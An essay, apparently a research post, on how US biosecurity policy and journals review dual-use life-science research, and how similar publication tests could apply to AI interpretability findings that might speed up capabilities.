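The policy covers publication in one short paragraph. Journals "should consider" setting up procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research, the authors must describe their precautions and what their institution's reviewers decided. The policy contains no procedure for officials to review a finished manuscript the way the NSABB did in 2011. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health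 department's page about the policy, adds that officials do not intend to impede the publication of research.

Funding conditions could still affect what scientists publish. The risk plan a scientist agrees to may require them to tell a journal about the work before submitting a manuscript, and may include other controls on sharing information. Scientists must also consider "informational" risks when they classify a proposal, and officials list information hazards among the harmful consequences. Reviewers could therefore object to an experiment before anyone knows its results, partly because of what those results would teach other people.

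Purely computational work is mostly exempt. Scientists may build models and software, and even use them to design new kinds of biological agents, unless a country, institution or individual of concern takes part. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology but has not called for a ban (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

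### Deadlines and paused projects

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps all the projects NIH had flagged on hold until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, or until 18 October and 17 November if the count starts on 20 July. It separately gives agencies 180 days for their own guidance, which would be mid-January 2027. Apparently, by early December 2026, NIH had not issued its guidance and the government had not named the review body's members. If so, the projects are still on hold.

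There were 40 of these in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese republication of a report from *Science*. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses, without using a pathogen directly.

### Scientists' and officials' reactions

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He has also argued that funding agencies will no longer evaluate their own work. Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the policy would reduce safety and security risks while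 maintaining support for research.

Many scientists were critical. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but called the definitions broad, the penalties high and the difference between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. The society represents people who could lose grants, but it is right about the wording. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research on detecting, preventing and treating disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

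Lipsitch is harder to dismiss because he had wanted stricter rules for years. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him saying that the possible ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Two years earlier, he had given a more specific policy an A minus.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the aim was to "put a chill" on all research connected with infectious diseases. She pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't predict the results. Officials have partly allowed for this by excluding outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely, and by letting scientists report unexpected results. But the penalty for failing to recognise a dangerous result gives cautious scientists a reason to avoid whole subjects. The paused tuberculosis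 and antibody projects suggest that her fear is reasonable, although NIH paused them under the executive order, before the new review process existed.

Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill. Critics of the 2024 policy had already identified one gap, the lack of any reviewer independent of the agencies funding the work.

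### From manuscripts to grants, and from lists to risk

The table compares the American schemes.

| Scheme | What triggers review | Who reviews | Strongest outcome | Treatment of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB tools, 2007 | Any research of concern, whatever the agent | Authors, institutions or journals | Advice not to publish | The main subject |
| Policy of March 2012 | 15 agents and toxins, seven kinds of experiment | The funding agency | Classification or loss of funding | Part of the risk plan; agencies may request redaction |
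| Institutional rules, September 2014 | The same | The institution, then the agency | Loss of funding | Part of the risk plan |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | More harmful or transmissible influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | No regular review | No new funding | None |
| P3CO, 2017 | Enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens | A health department panel | Refusal to fund | Considered before funding |
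| Combined policy, 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | The institution, the agency and sometimes its department | Refusal to fund | Part of the risk plan |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any agent, seven outcomes, serious consequences | The investigator, the institution and a government-wide body | Ban on funding, and up to five years without new grants | Possible funding conditions; optional review by journals |

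The government has become much stricter since 2005, when the NSABB supported publishing the papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. Today a team could not get federal money to bring back an extinct virus like that one. The H5N1 experiments would probably be ineligible too, because they made a virus more transmissible.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the latest change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. The board also used no list in 2007, when it was only giving advice. Once officials began to enforce rules, a list let every scientist tell whether the rules applied, but it missed dangerous work on unlisted agents. Without a list, the government can cover new threats such as mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.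 But scientists now have to predict how others will judge a risk, and they can lose their funding if they get it wrong.

### RAND's procedure for disclosure

American officials now concentrate on experiments, so institutions and journals decide most questions about disclosure. The Meselson Center at RAND, which studies biological threats, wrote its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* partly to make such decisions about its own research. The framework covers subjects that the older rules mostly missed, such as AI in biology. To warn about open publication, it recounts how al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical journals. The group built a crude laboratory and started growing the bacteria, but never carried out its plan.

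RAND's researchers fill in a form with two parts. The first has 10 questions, takes under half an hour and goes to the center's leaders with the project proposal. A researcher who expects no information hazard answers "no" to the first question and skips most of the rest. Anyone else describes the information, the people who might misuse it, the harm they could do and the benefits that would be lost by keeping it secret.

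The second part has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers complete it within eight weeks of starting the project, and no later than halfway through. They score the likelihood of harm from 1 to 5, and answer questions about how well people could prevent, detect or trace misuse. They can answer "I don't know" to some of these. At the end of the project, before publication, the team goes through both parts again in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

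Reviewers average the scores for likelihood and for consequences and find the result on a five-by-five grid. It falls into one of four groups:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Continue without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Continue, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Continue, but share the results only with people who need them |
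| Critical | Do not do the research |

In RAND's example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group, so its researchers would publish without the method or sensitive datasets. That is a substantial restriction for a fairly low consequence score.

The grid's designers acknowledge that it is least reliable for rare disasters. A 0.01% chance of harm and a 1% chance can receive the same likelihood score. If the harm were a million deaths, the expected deaths would be 100 and 10,000, yet both projects would get the same rating. The designers recommend calculating such cases directly and using the grid as only one way to assess the risk.

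An independent review entity can give a second opinion, but the center's leaders convene it only when they think a case is new, severe or difficult. Some of its members work for RAND and others come from outside. The entity may recommend publication, redaction, restricted circulation or stopping the work, but the leaders decide. RAND suggests that institutions keep records of their decisions and consider publishing anonymous summaries.

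RAND's team tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects. This tested whether researchers could complete the form, but not whether using it prevents harm. One expert the team consulted doubted that restricting circulation would work, because information is very hard to control once someone has given it to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

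## Does review before publication work?

Most of the evidence about other reviews is as limited as RAND's trial of its form. Funders and journals can count the projects and papers they examined, but hardly anyone has checked whether they picked out the right ones.

### What success would mean

Review works if reviewers catch risky results, release harmless ones quickly and prevent some harm. Researchers could measure the first two by testing reviewers and recording how long each review takes. Prevented harm is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the review.

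The lack of known disasters is weak evidence that review works. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found no source that definitively attributed an outbreak or other incident to gain-of-function research of concern. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, one thought such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the other seven named no definite case. If experts disagree this much about such a closely studied outbreak, they could easily miss a smaller one.

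Even a record with no attacks would be weak evidence that review works, because attacks that use published research are probably rare with or without it. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year without review and 0.5% with it. The chance of 20 attack-free years is then 82% without review and 90% with it. Someone who began 50% confident that review works would be only about 52.5% confident after those 20 years.

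An attacker might also use papers that no reviewer would have stopped. Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme copied methods from articles in *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. Reviewers looking for alarming new results would probably have approved a routine laboratory method.

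### Projects reviewed before funding

The health department's P3CO panel, which judged proposals to work with enhanced pandemic pathogens, reviewed only four projects in total. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the department's preparedness office, reports that the panel approved two bird flu projects with changes, after deciding that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. It rejected the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two. NIH funded the remaining work in one of those projects and did not fund the other at all.

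The panel therefore changed or refused something in all four projects it saw, but it could judge only what NIH sent it. The small number might mean that very few scientists proposed such work, or that NIH failed to recognise most of the proposals.

NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents and toxins covered by the older dual-use rules. Most of these would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the panel did not need to see them all. Agencies reported the outcomes of their dual-use reviews to the White House in December 2024 but have not published them. GAO recommended that they share more with the public, and the health department neither agreed nor disagreed.

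Approval also took years, though mostly for reasons other than the review itself. Both approved flu projects had passed scientific review in 2013. The funding pause stopped the disputed experiments in 2014, NIH referred the projects to the panel in 2018, and the money was available again in 2019.

The NSABB had already criticised how few projects the rules caught. In January 2023 two of its working groups presented a draft report on how well the rules worked, and NSABB (2023) listed the effectiveness of the P3CO framework as its first subject. According to RAND's researchers, the board concluded that the policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work, did not involve scientists early enough and gave the public little information. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has long criticised this research, reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers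 say* that the board complained that NIH referred few projects, and adds that almost nobody outside the process knew who sat on the panel.

Part of the problem was that NIH had to refer work that scientists "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that GAO asked for a written standard in January 2023. The health department still hadn't produced one in December 2025, and the government replaced the policy seven months later, after reviewers had worked with the undefined phrase for more than eight years.

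### Manuscripts at journals

Journals have examined far more work than the P3CO panel has and stopped almost none of it. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected the figures that publishers and funders had released. The table adds later counts from the National Academies.

| Reviewer and period | Number considered | Number flagged | Refused on security grounds | Source |
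|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology (ASM) journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | None | Rappert |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None | Rappert |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | Not reported | 6 | None | National Academies |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Not reported | 3 grant proposals | None | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not reported | 2 grant proposals | None; both failed on scientific merit | Rappert |

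The ASM journals gave extra biosecurity review to about one manuscript in 5,300, and the Nature group flagged about one in 2,600. Whether these rates are too low depends on how many manuscripts warranted extra review, which nobody has measured. If one in 1,000 of the ASM manuscripts did, there were 16, and the editors, who gave extra review to three, missed at least 13. If one in 10,000 did, there were one or two, and the editors were slightly overcautious.

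Rappert found the low counts remarkable because the United States had increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, with much of that money going to the type of work most likely to cause concern. The National Academies reported that some people took the few referrals to the NSABB as a sign that there was no significant problem, while others thought reviewers were missing dangerous papers. The committee could not settle the question because nobody collects figures on rejected or altered papers across journals.

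*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American Society for Microbiology's 16 journals screen submissions. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and the names of dangerous agents, and a person also goes through a set of questions. The editor-in-chief examines anything flagged and may send it to a committee that includes current and former members of the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The journals have never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, although they have published some with editorials explaining the issues.

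*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that journal editors almost always chose full publication, usually after asking for more detail about safety measures. But *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) mentions a journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax because of security concerns. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* says editors have persuaded authors to redact or modify details "on several occasions", but gives no count.

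Journals can also ignore outside advice. In 2005 *Science* printed an editorial beside the 1918 flu paper but did not make the changes the NSABB had suggested to the text. That year a health official also objected to a paper that modelled an attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. The National Academy of Sciences, whose journal had accepted the paper, delayed it and met government representatives to hear their case, then published it as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president.

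One reason for this pattern is that review takes place when a paper's authors have the most to lose. Scientists' careers depend on publication, and the National Academies describe this as a strong disincentive to impose restrictions at that stage. An editor who blocks a paper immediately harms identifiable authors to prevent something that may never happen.

### Training, coverage and shared rules

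Many editors and scientists are poorly prepared to recognise a dangerous paper. Musunuri and colleagues report that only a minority of life-science journals have written policies for assessing dual-use risks. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* cites an earlier study by Patrone and colleagues as evidence that journals and reviewers hardly ever reject a submission on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies that reviewers and editors lacked proper training and that it was unfair to ask journals to do the screening. Tim Stearns of Stanford University said that few colleagues in his highly regarded biology department knew the work of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

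In 2017 a National Academies committee concluded that most life scientists knew little about biosecurity. It found that policies on communicating risky results were fragmented, that journals had no shared approach, and that editors had no systematic way to ask government experts about a worrying manuscript. The committee found few cases of detailed review or restriction, and said institutions were not adequately assessing or sharing what they had learned from them.

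The government had meanwhile reduced the advice it received on these decisions. In April 2012, during the H5N1 dispute, officials removed the NSABB's authority to review particular experiments that raised new or unusually complex questions, according to the National Academies. By 2017, no agency had reported using the voluntary redactions that the March 2012 policy allowed.

Clearer responsibility does not help if institutions interpret the same rule differently. For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in October 2024 to discuss that year's new policy. Participants supported its goals but found its language so ambiguous that two institutions could apply it very differently. The researchers recruited participants by invitation and did not ask them to classify the same experiments,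 so the workshop shows that these practitioners expected disagreement but does not measure how much would have occurred.

Review also does little about research that no reviewer sees. Musunuri and colleagues cite the Global Health Security Index, which found that only 1% of countries had adequate reviews for research on especially dangerous pathogens. Six of the ten countries in their table of COVID-19 publications scored zero for dual-use oversight. Researchers had also begun posting many more papers online before peer review.

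### The botulinum toxin sequence of 2013

Redaction did go ahead in at least one prominent case. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced that they had found a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. The new toxin had no known antidote at the time, so they withheld the strain's genetic information. Musunuri and colleagues report that editors, authors and several government agencies discussed the matter, and that *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* redacted key gene sequences from two papers.

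Scientists later found that existing antitoxins could block the toxin, so the main reason for withholding its sequence was mistaken. The decision may still have been sensible given what the researchers knew at the time. Outsiders who had the sequence might have questioned that reason sooner, although a proper test also required the toxin itself.

Redaction was easier here than for the bird flu papers because the authors wanted it and one journal was handling both manuscripts. Whether it prevented an attack is unknown, since nobody knows if anyone would have used the sequence. The case does show why somebody should keep checking whether the reason for a redaction still holds. If details are withheld because no antidote is known to work, researchers can test the available ones and release the details once one does.

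Imperiale and Relman (2017), in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, give the botulinum decision as an example of how scientists and officials improvise in such cases. They think it is hard to define in advance what information to withhold, because the answer depends on the subject, the available countermeasures and even the political situation. They do consider one case easy, arguing that nobody should try to make an airborne form of HIV because it is unlikely to arise naturally and the experiment would have no benefit. Most manuscripts that reach an editor will be much harder to judge.

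### The horsepox paper of 2018

In January 2018, five years after the botulinum announcement, *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's paper on building horsepox virus from manufactured DNA. Horsepox is related to smallpox and no longer known to exist in nature. The team hoped the virus would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, while critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The journal's dual-use committee had considered the risks before publication.

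The editors noticed the danger and decided to publish anyway, so people who think they were wrong would blame their judgment rather than their screening. Before that, American oversight had not covered the work, because horsepox was not one of the 15 agents that triggered review and the research was done in Canada with money from a private company. Canada has broader rules, and Musunuri and colleagues note that institutions there must assess dual-use risks whatever the source of funding.

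Imperiale and Relman describe three ways a dangerous result can reach an editor. The experiment may have produced a surprise, it may have escaped the usual funding review, or reviewers may have foreseen the danger and approved the work because they expected large benefits. To American reviewers, the horsepox work was a case that had escaped funding review. A journal's check is most valuable in such cases because it may be the first, but it comes very late. Journalists had reported the result in 2017, so by the time the paper appeared people already knew the virus could be built, and the editors could only have withheld the details.

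### Controlled access through IBBIS

A more recent case comes closer to the system that nobody could set up for the bird flu papers. In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of the software that companies use to check orders for manufactured DNA. The team used AI design tools to alter the sequences of known toxins and other dangerous proteins, and the software missed many of the altered versions. Before publishing, the team privately warned software developers and DNA companies, and most of the developers improved their products. The best updates still missed a small share of the altered proteins most likely to work.

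The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but anyone who wants the sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. Reviewers then decide how much to give them, and stricter conditions apply to more hazardous material.

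This arrangement resolves several problems that caused the redaction plan to fail in 2012. IBBIS holds the data, decides who qualifies for access and can consider requests from many countries. *Science* was also willing to publish on these terms. But the study was unusually well suited to controlled access. It exposed a flaw in existing defences, and the team could identify the small group of people able to repair it. The team also planned the restrictions before publication rather than accepting them under pressure.

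It is less clear how well IBBIS decides who gets access. A useful evaluation would report how many people applied, how long they waited, how many legitimate researchers IBBIS turned away and whether any restricted material leaked. Without this information, the IBBIS example shows that a journal and an outside organisation can run controlled access, but not that doing so keeps dangerous people out.

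### Review at AI conferences

Machine-learning researchers have much less experience of reviewing papers for possible harm. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began requiring authors to state their work's broader impact and allowed technical reviewers to refer papers to ethics reviewers. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year. Its organisers reported that they rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven others on condition that the authors addressed the concerns.

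Those rejections amount to roughly one submission in 2,400. As with the journals, this rate does not measure how many harmful papers reviewers missed. It is also weak evidence about findings that speed up AI capabilities, since ethics reviewers deal with many other concerns, such as privacy, discrimination and the consent of people whose data researchers use.

In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Under its guidance, authors should mention harmful applications if there is a direct path to them, but need not point out that a generic method for improving the training of neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. An interpretability finding that made training cheaper would pass easily, because its harm would be just as indirect.

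NeurIPS has tested the consistency of its ordinary reviewing more thoroughly than biologists have tested biosecurity review. In 2021 the organisers had two independent committees review each of 882 submissions, and the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if they had rerun the process. The committees were judging scientific quality, which reviewers have plenty of practice assessing. Judgments of danger might be less consistent, because few reviewers have made many of them or learned whether they were right.

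### Proposal: two panels, the same papers

Biosecurity reviewers could take a similar test. Organisers would collect 1,000 finished papers, including some that worried earlier reviewers and many that did not, and remove the authors' names. They would leave out famous cases such as the H5N1 papers, because reviewers would remember the outcome. Two panels with similar expertise and the same instructions would separately decide whether to publish each paper in full, redact it, delay it or restrict its circulation.

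Simple agreement would be a misleading score, because almost all the papers would be harmless. Suppose each panel flags 20 papers and they have 10 in common. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither flagged, so they agree on 98% of all papers. But if each panel had picked 20 papers at random, they would still have agreed about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

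κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This fits with each panel having flagged only half of the papers the other flagged.

The overlap could also help estimate how many risky papers both panels missed, which the journals' counts leave open. If every flagged paper is risky and the panels work independently, the second panel flags about the same share of all risky papers as of those the first panel flagged. That share is 10 out of 20, so the 20 papers the second panel flagged would be about half of a total of 40. The panels would have found 30 between them and missed about 10. In practice, panels tend to miss the same kinds of papers, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

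With more panels, the organisers could also test some complaints about the H5N1 review. One panel might hear from the papers' authors while another saw only the manuscripts. If the first panel regularly approved more papers, that would support the concern that the NSABB relied too much on people who wanted to publish. Another test could compare panels of specialists in the subject with panels of scientists from neighbouring fields. These tests would measure only whether panels agree, and panels could agree on a wrong decision.

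### Proposal: old interpretability papers

Researchers can test reviewers' predictions only on papers whose later history is known. Some interpretability papers qualify, because researchers can trace which findings later capabilities papers credited and used. A test might include 40 findings from 2020 to 2023 that capabilities researchers later used, and 160 of similar age and early prominence that they didn't. Reviewers would read each paper in its original form and estimate the chance that capabilities researchers would build on it within three years.

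The organisers could score the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the reviewer's estimate and *o* is 1 if capabilities researchers used the finding and 0 if they did not. Someone who knew only that a fifth of the papers were used could answer 20% every time and score 0.16. Reviewers would have to score below 0.16 to do better than that.

Hindsight would be the main problem. Many interpretability researchers know that H3's designers drew on induction heads, so they would recognise that finding as useful. The organisers could ask reviewers which findings' later uses they already knew about, and discard their answers on those findings. They could also recruit people from nearby fields, or use a language model trained only on text written before the papers came out.

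In this test, a reviewer who correctly predicted that a company would use a finding in secret would appear to be wrong. Used papers would also be much more common in the test than in the real literature. Suppose reviewers flagged 32 of the 40 used papers and 16 of the 160 others. Two-thirds of their flags would be correct, but if only 1% of real papers were used, the same error rates would make only about 7% of flags correct. The reviewers would have caught 80% of the used papers in the test, but with a sample of just 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

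Reviewers could test whether holding papers back makes a difference by running a randomised trial on findings about which they were evenly divided. They would publish half at once, hold the other half for three months, and compare how soon capabilities and safety researchers built on each group. This would measure how soon the findings were used, but not how much they sped up AI capabilities. The trial would also need many such cases. The Nature group flagged about seven papers a year between 2005 and 2008. At that rate, a single publisher would need about 14 years to collect 100 cases, even if reviewers were evenly divided on every flagged paper.

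## Applying the biosecurity tests to interpretability findings

Authors can't wait 14 years for a trial before deciding what to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda for the field, lists as an open question how to communicate results with the least risk of misuse. Biology already has a standard, which the NSABB applied to the bird flu papers in 2012. The board favoured free communication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Taken literally, this standard would clear almost every interpretability finding that speeds up capabilities.

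### The standard's wording

The word "directly" accounts for most of what the test excludes. In 2007 the NSABB told reviewers to consider what else someone would need to misuse a result. To use a paper on a new training method, a reader needs chips, data and a working training program. A few companies have all of these and can go very directly from the paper to a stronger model. That model would not lead directly to a disaster, because the outcome depends on how the model behaves and whether its developers can control it.

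The word "misused" fits even less well. A company that reads about a cheaper way to train models and adopts it is using the paper as most machine-learning authors would hope. People who think faster progress is dangerous would still call the result harmful, but the harm would come from ordinary use.

Reviewers also need a way to measure "significant". One rough unit for a capabilities finding is months of normal progress. If training efficiency doubles every year, the 20% saving reported for Hyena equals a little under four months of progress, and a 90% saving would equal more than three years. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough on superposition could bring a saving of the larger kind. Publishing either saving would speed up progress by fewer months if other people were about to find it.

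"Near-term" could refer to when a developer adopts a training method or to when harm results. Adoption might happen within days, while any loss of control would come later, perhaps years later, from a system nobody has built yet. Reviewers will find the risk urgent if they date it from adoption, but will clear the paper for publication if they date it from the harm.

The exception for overwhelming risks doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who believes uncontrolled AI could kill everyone might apply it to any finding that helps developers at all, which would rule out most machine-learning research. To use the exception sensibly, reviewers would have to estimate how much each finding adds to the danger, which is usually very little.

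### Where the comparison with pathogens fails

The NSABB was worried about people who wanted to cause harm but lacked the instructions. The most likely users of a capabilities finding are well-funded companies with their own research teams. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies the release of powerful AI models, but its main point, that withholding something delays only people who have no other way to get it, also applies to findings.

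Suppose a leading developer would take an average of 6 months to find a withheld result, and a safety group outside the leading companies would take 24. After a year of secrecy, the developer would have an 86% chance of having found the result, and the safety group 39%. Publishing it at the start would have raised the developer's chance of having it by 14 percentage points and the safety group's by 61. Commey cautions that such a gap doesn't prove release is better, because release also helps people who would never have found the result themselves, which in this case would include well-funded companies just behind the leaders.

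People also disagree about whether faster progress is a harm. Everyone on the NSABB agreed that a flu pandemic would be terrible, so its members could argue about how likely the papers were to cause one. Two reviewers of an interpretability paper might agree on every fact and still vote differently, because one thinks speeding up AI by a month leaves less time for safety work and the other thinks it brings better medicine a month sooner. A test can help them estimate the acceleration, but they will still have to decide how harmful it is, if at all.

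There is also no list of dangerous agents to start from. No feature or circuit is dangerous in every network the way the 1918 flu virus is dangerous in every laboratory. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy replaced its list of agents with seven outcomes, and reviewers could try to write a similar list for AI. But the obvious candidates, such as cheaper training, longer memory and better reasoning, are what most of the field is trying to achieve, so the list would cover thousands of papers. It would also need revision more often than the biology policy, which officials have to review only once every four years, because most of the training methods discussed here did not exist four years ago.

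### What carries over

In interpretability, as in biosecurity, authors can't take back a result once people have read it. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that even if someone removed every copy from the internet, a reader could rebuild the method from memory.

Useful details are often also risky. Knowing which mutations make a flu virus dangerous could help officials recognise one or help someone build one. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, developers can use a probe's score to warn a user about a false claim or to reward a model during training. The NSABB suggested that authors try to "decouple" the worrying material from the rest, but this works only if the two can be separated.

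Reviewers in both fields also have to decide with incomplete evidence. The NSABB voted while its members still disagreed about what Fouchier's virus could do, and the first readers of the H3 paper could only guess whether the design would work in larger models. The NSABB's minority also worried that close attention to the laboratory mutations might distract officials from more important ones in nature. Publishing a detector for one kind of deception could have a similar effect if safety teams then stopped looking for other kinds.

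### Five questions for an interpretability finding

Under the NSABB's procedure, reviewers look for a risk first and stop if they find none. That order would also suit interpretability, with different questions:

1. How directly does the finding yield a gain? A developer may be able to use it in the next training run, or may have to invent something first.
2. How large is the gain, and does it last as models grow?
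3. How soon would others find it?
4. How much does safety work need it?
5. Would a partial release keep that benefit?

Many findings will pass the second question, because few changes to a network's design keep their value in larger models. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, someone asked which changes other than attention had kept their value, and a commenter named three offhand: connections that let information skip layers, better ways of marking word order, and a method of keeping activations at a steady scale.

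The third question needs care because, as Shevlane and Dafoe warn, nobody will hold back if every group expects another to publish. Authors should therefore ask how soon the result would reach people who don't follow the test. The answer limits how long a delay is worthwhile, but authors should still consider one.

For the fourth question, reviewers should count outside safety researchers separately from those at the leading companies, who may soon learn of the result anyway. For the fifth, they can use Navaie's distinction between the evidence for a safety claim, which researchers should disclose, and the means of building something, which they can hold back. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug.

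The authors should publish if the capability gain is small or fades as models grow, or if there is no visible way to use the finding to build a better model. Otherwise they should look for a partial release. They should restrict the whole result only if the gain is large, others would take a long time to find the result, and no partial release would be adequate. Every delay should have an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner.

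The table gives rough answers for five kinds of finding. In the last row, the gain goes to people who want to misuse an existing model.

| Finding | Directness | Size and duration | Rediscovery | Safety need | Partial release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account of a small circuit | No visible route to a gain | None expected | Hardly matters | Moderate: checking, teaching | Unnecessary |
| Analysis that points to a better architecture | Someone must still build and test the design | Unknown until tested at several sizes | Months if the weakness is well known, perhaps years if not | High for the explanation, low for the design | Keeps most of the benefit |
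| Method for training on internal signals | A developer can try it at once | Large on one problem, unknown in leading models | Soon, because the parts are public | High, especially its effect on monitoring | Keeps some of it |
| Tool that fully explains any network | Probably direct | Possibly enormous | Unknown | Very high | Might keep much of it, if people can use the tool without having a copy |
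| Weakness in a deployed model's safeguards | Direct | Lasts until somebody repairs it | Weeks or months | High for the developer, moderate for others | Keeps most of it |

### An account of a small circuit

No developer could train a better model with an account of how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, so its authors should publish everything, including the code, without delay.

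The code matters because explanations are often wrong and outsiders seldom check them. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, two of them in mechanistic interpretability, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot, but if such checks were common, at least one paper would probably have mentioned one.

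Induction heads are an awkward precedent for this test. They are also small circuits, so the test would probably have allowed publication of the account that H3's designers later used. In hindsight that seems acceptable, since nothing suggests that the account brought better models much sooner. Still, induction heads help explain how a model learns from whatever text it is given, whereas the city circuit explains one narrow skill. Authors should treat a mechanism that general as a possible guide to better architectures, and a circuit that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests as a safeguard weakness.

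Few people would object to publishing the city circuit. Hobbhahn and Chan rate such findings as very low risk. James Payor might still prefer a small audience, but he objected to publishing circuits research partly because of the attention that a whole line of research attracts, which a test of single findings can't measure.

### An analysis that points to a better architecture

Suppose researchers discover why transformers waste computation on some common task and how a different design could avoid the waste. They should first measure how much computation the design saves in models of several sizes. If the saving is small or shrinks as the models grow, they should publish the whole analysis.

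If the saving is large and growing, a team should publish its explanation of existing models and hold back the new design and the scaling results for up to six months. Safety researchers mostly need the explanation, because it concerns models that people already use. A tenfold saving would justify the delay, but a 20% saving probably would not.

The delay would give a trusted group of safety teams time to test existing monitors on the new design and adapt any that failed. Researchers developed many of their current tools on transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transfer to other architectures among the field's open problems. The authors would release the rest when the group finished, when somebody else published a similar design, or after six months, whichever came first.

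Redaction could probably delay others by about six months at most, because a skilled reader can often work out what was left out. H3's designers turned a published explanation into a new architecture in less than ten months.

People who favour a trusted circle would draw the opposite lesson from H3 and withhold the explanation as well. They have a point if the explanation makes the new design obvious, because a partial release then hides almost nothing. Supporters of open publication would reply that companies are already looking for cheaper designs, so the authors would lose outside criticism in exchange for a delay of a few months at most. Stephen Casper's advice applies even earlier, when researchers choose a project. He might say that safety researchers should have chosen a different one if the aim was to find a more efficient design.

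### A method for training on internal signals

Prasad and colleagues have already published Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations, so it is too late to withhold its central idea. The test is more useful for later versions of the method, such as one that works on many tasks or in the largest models.

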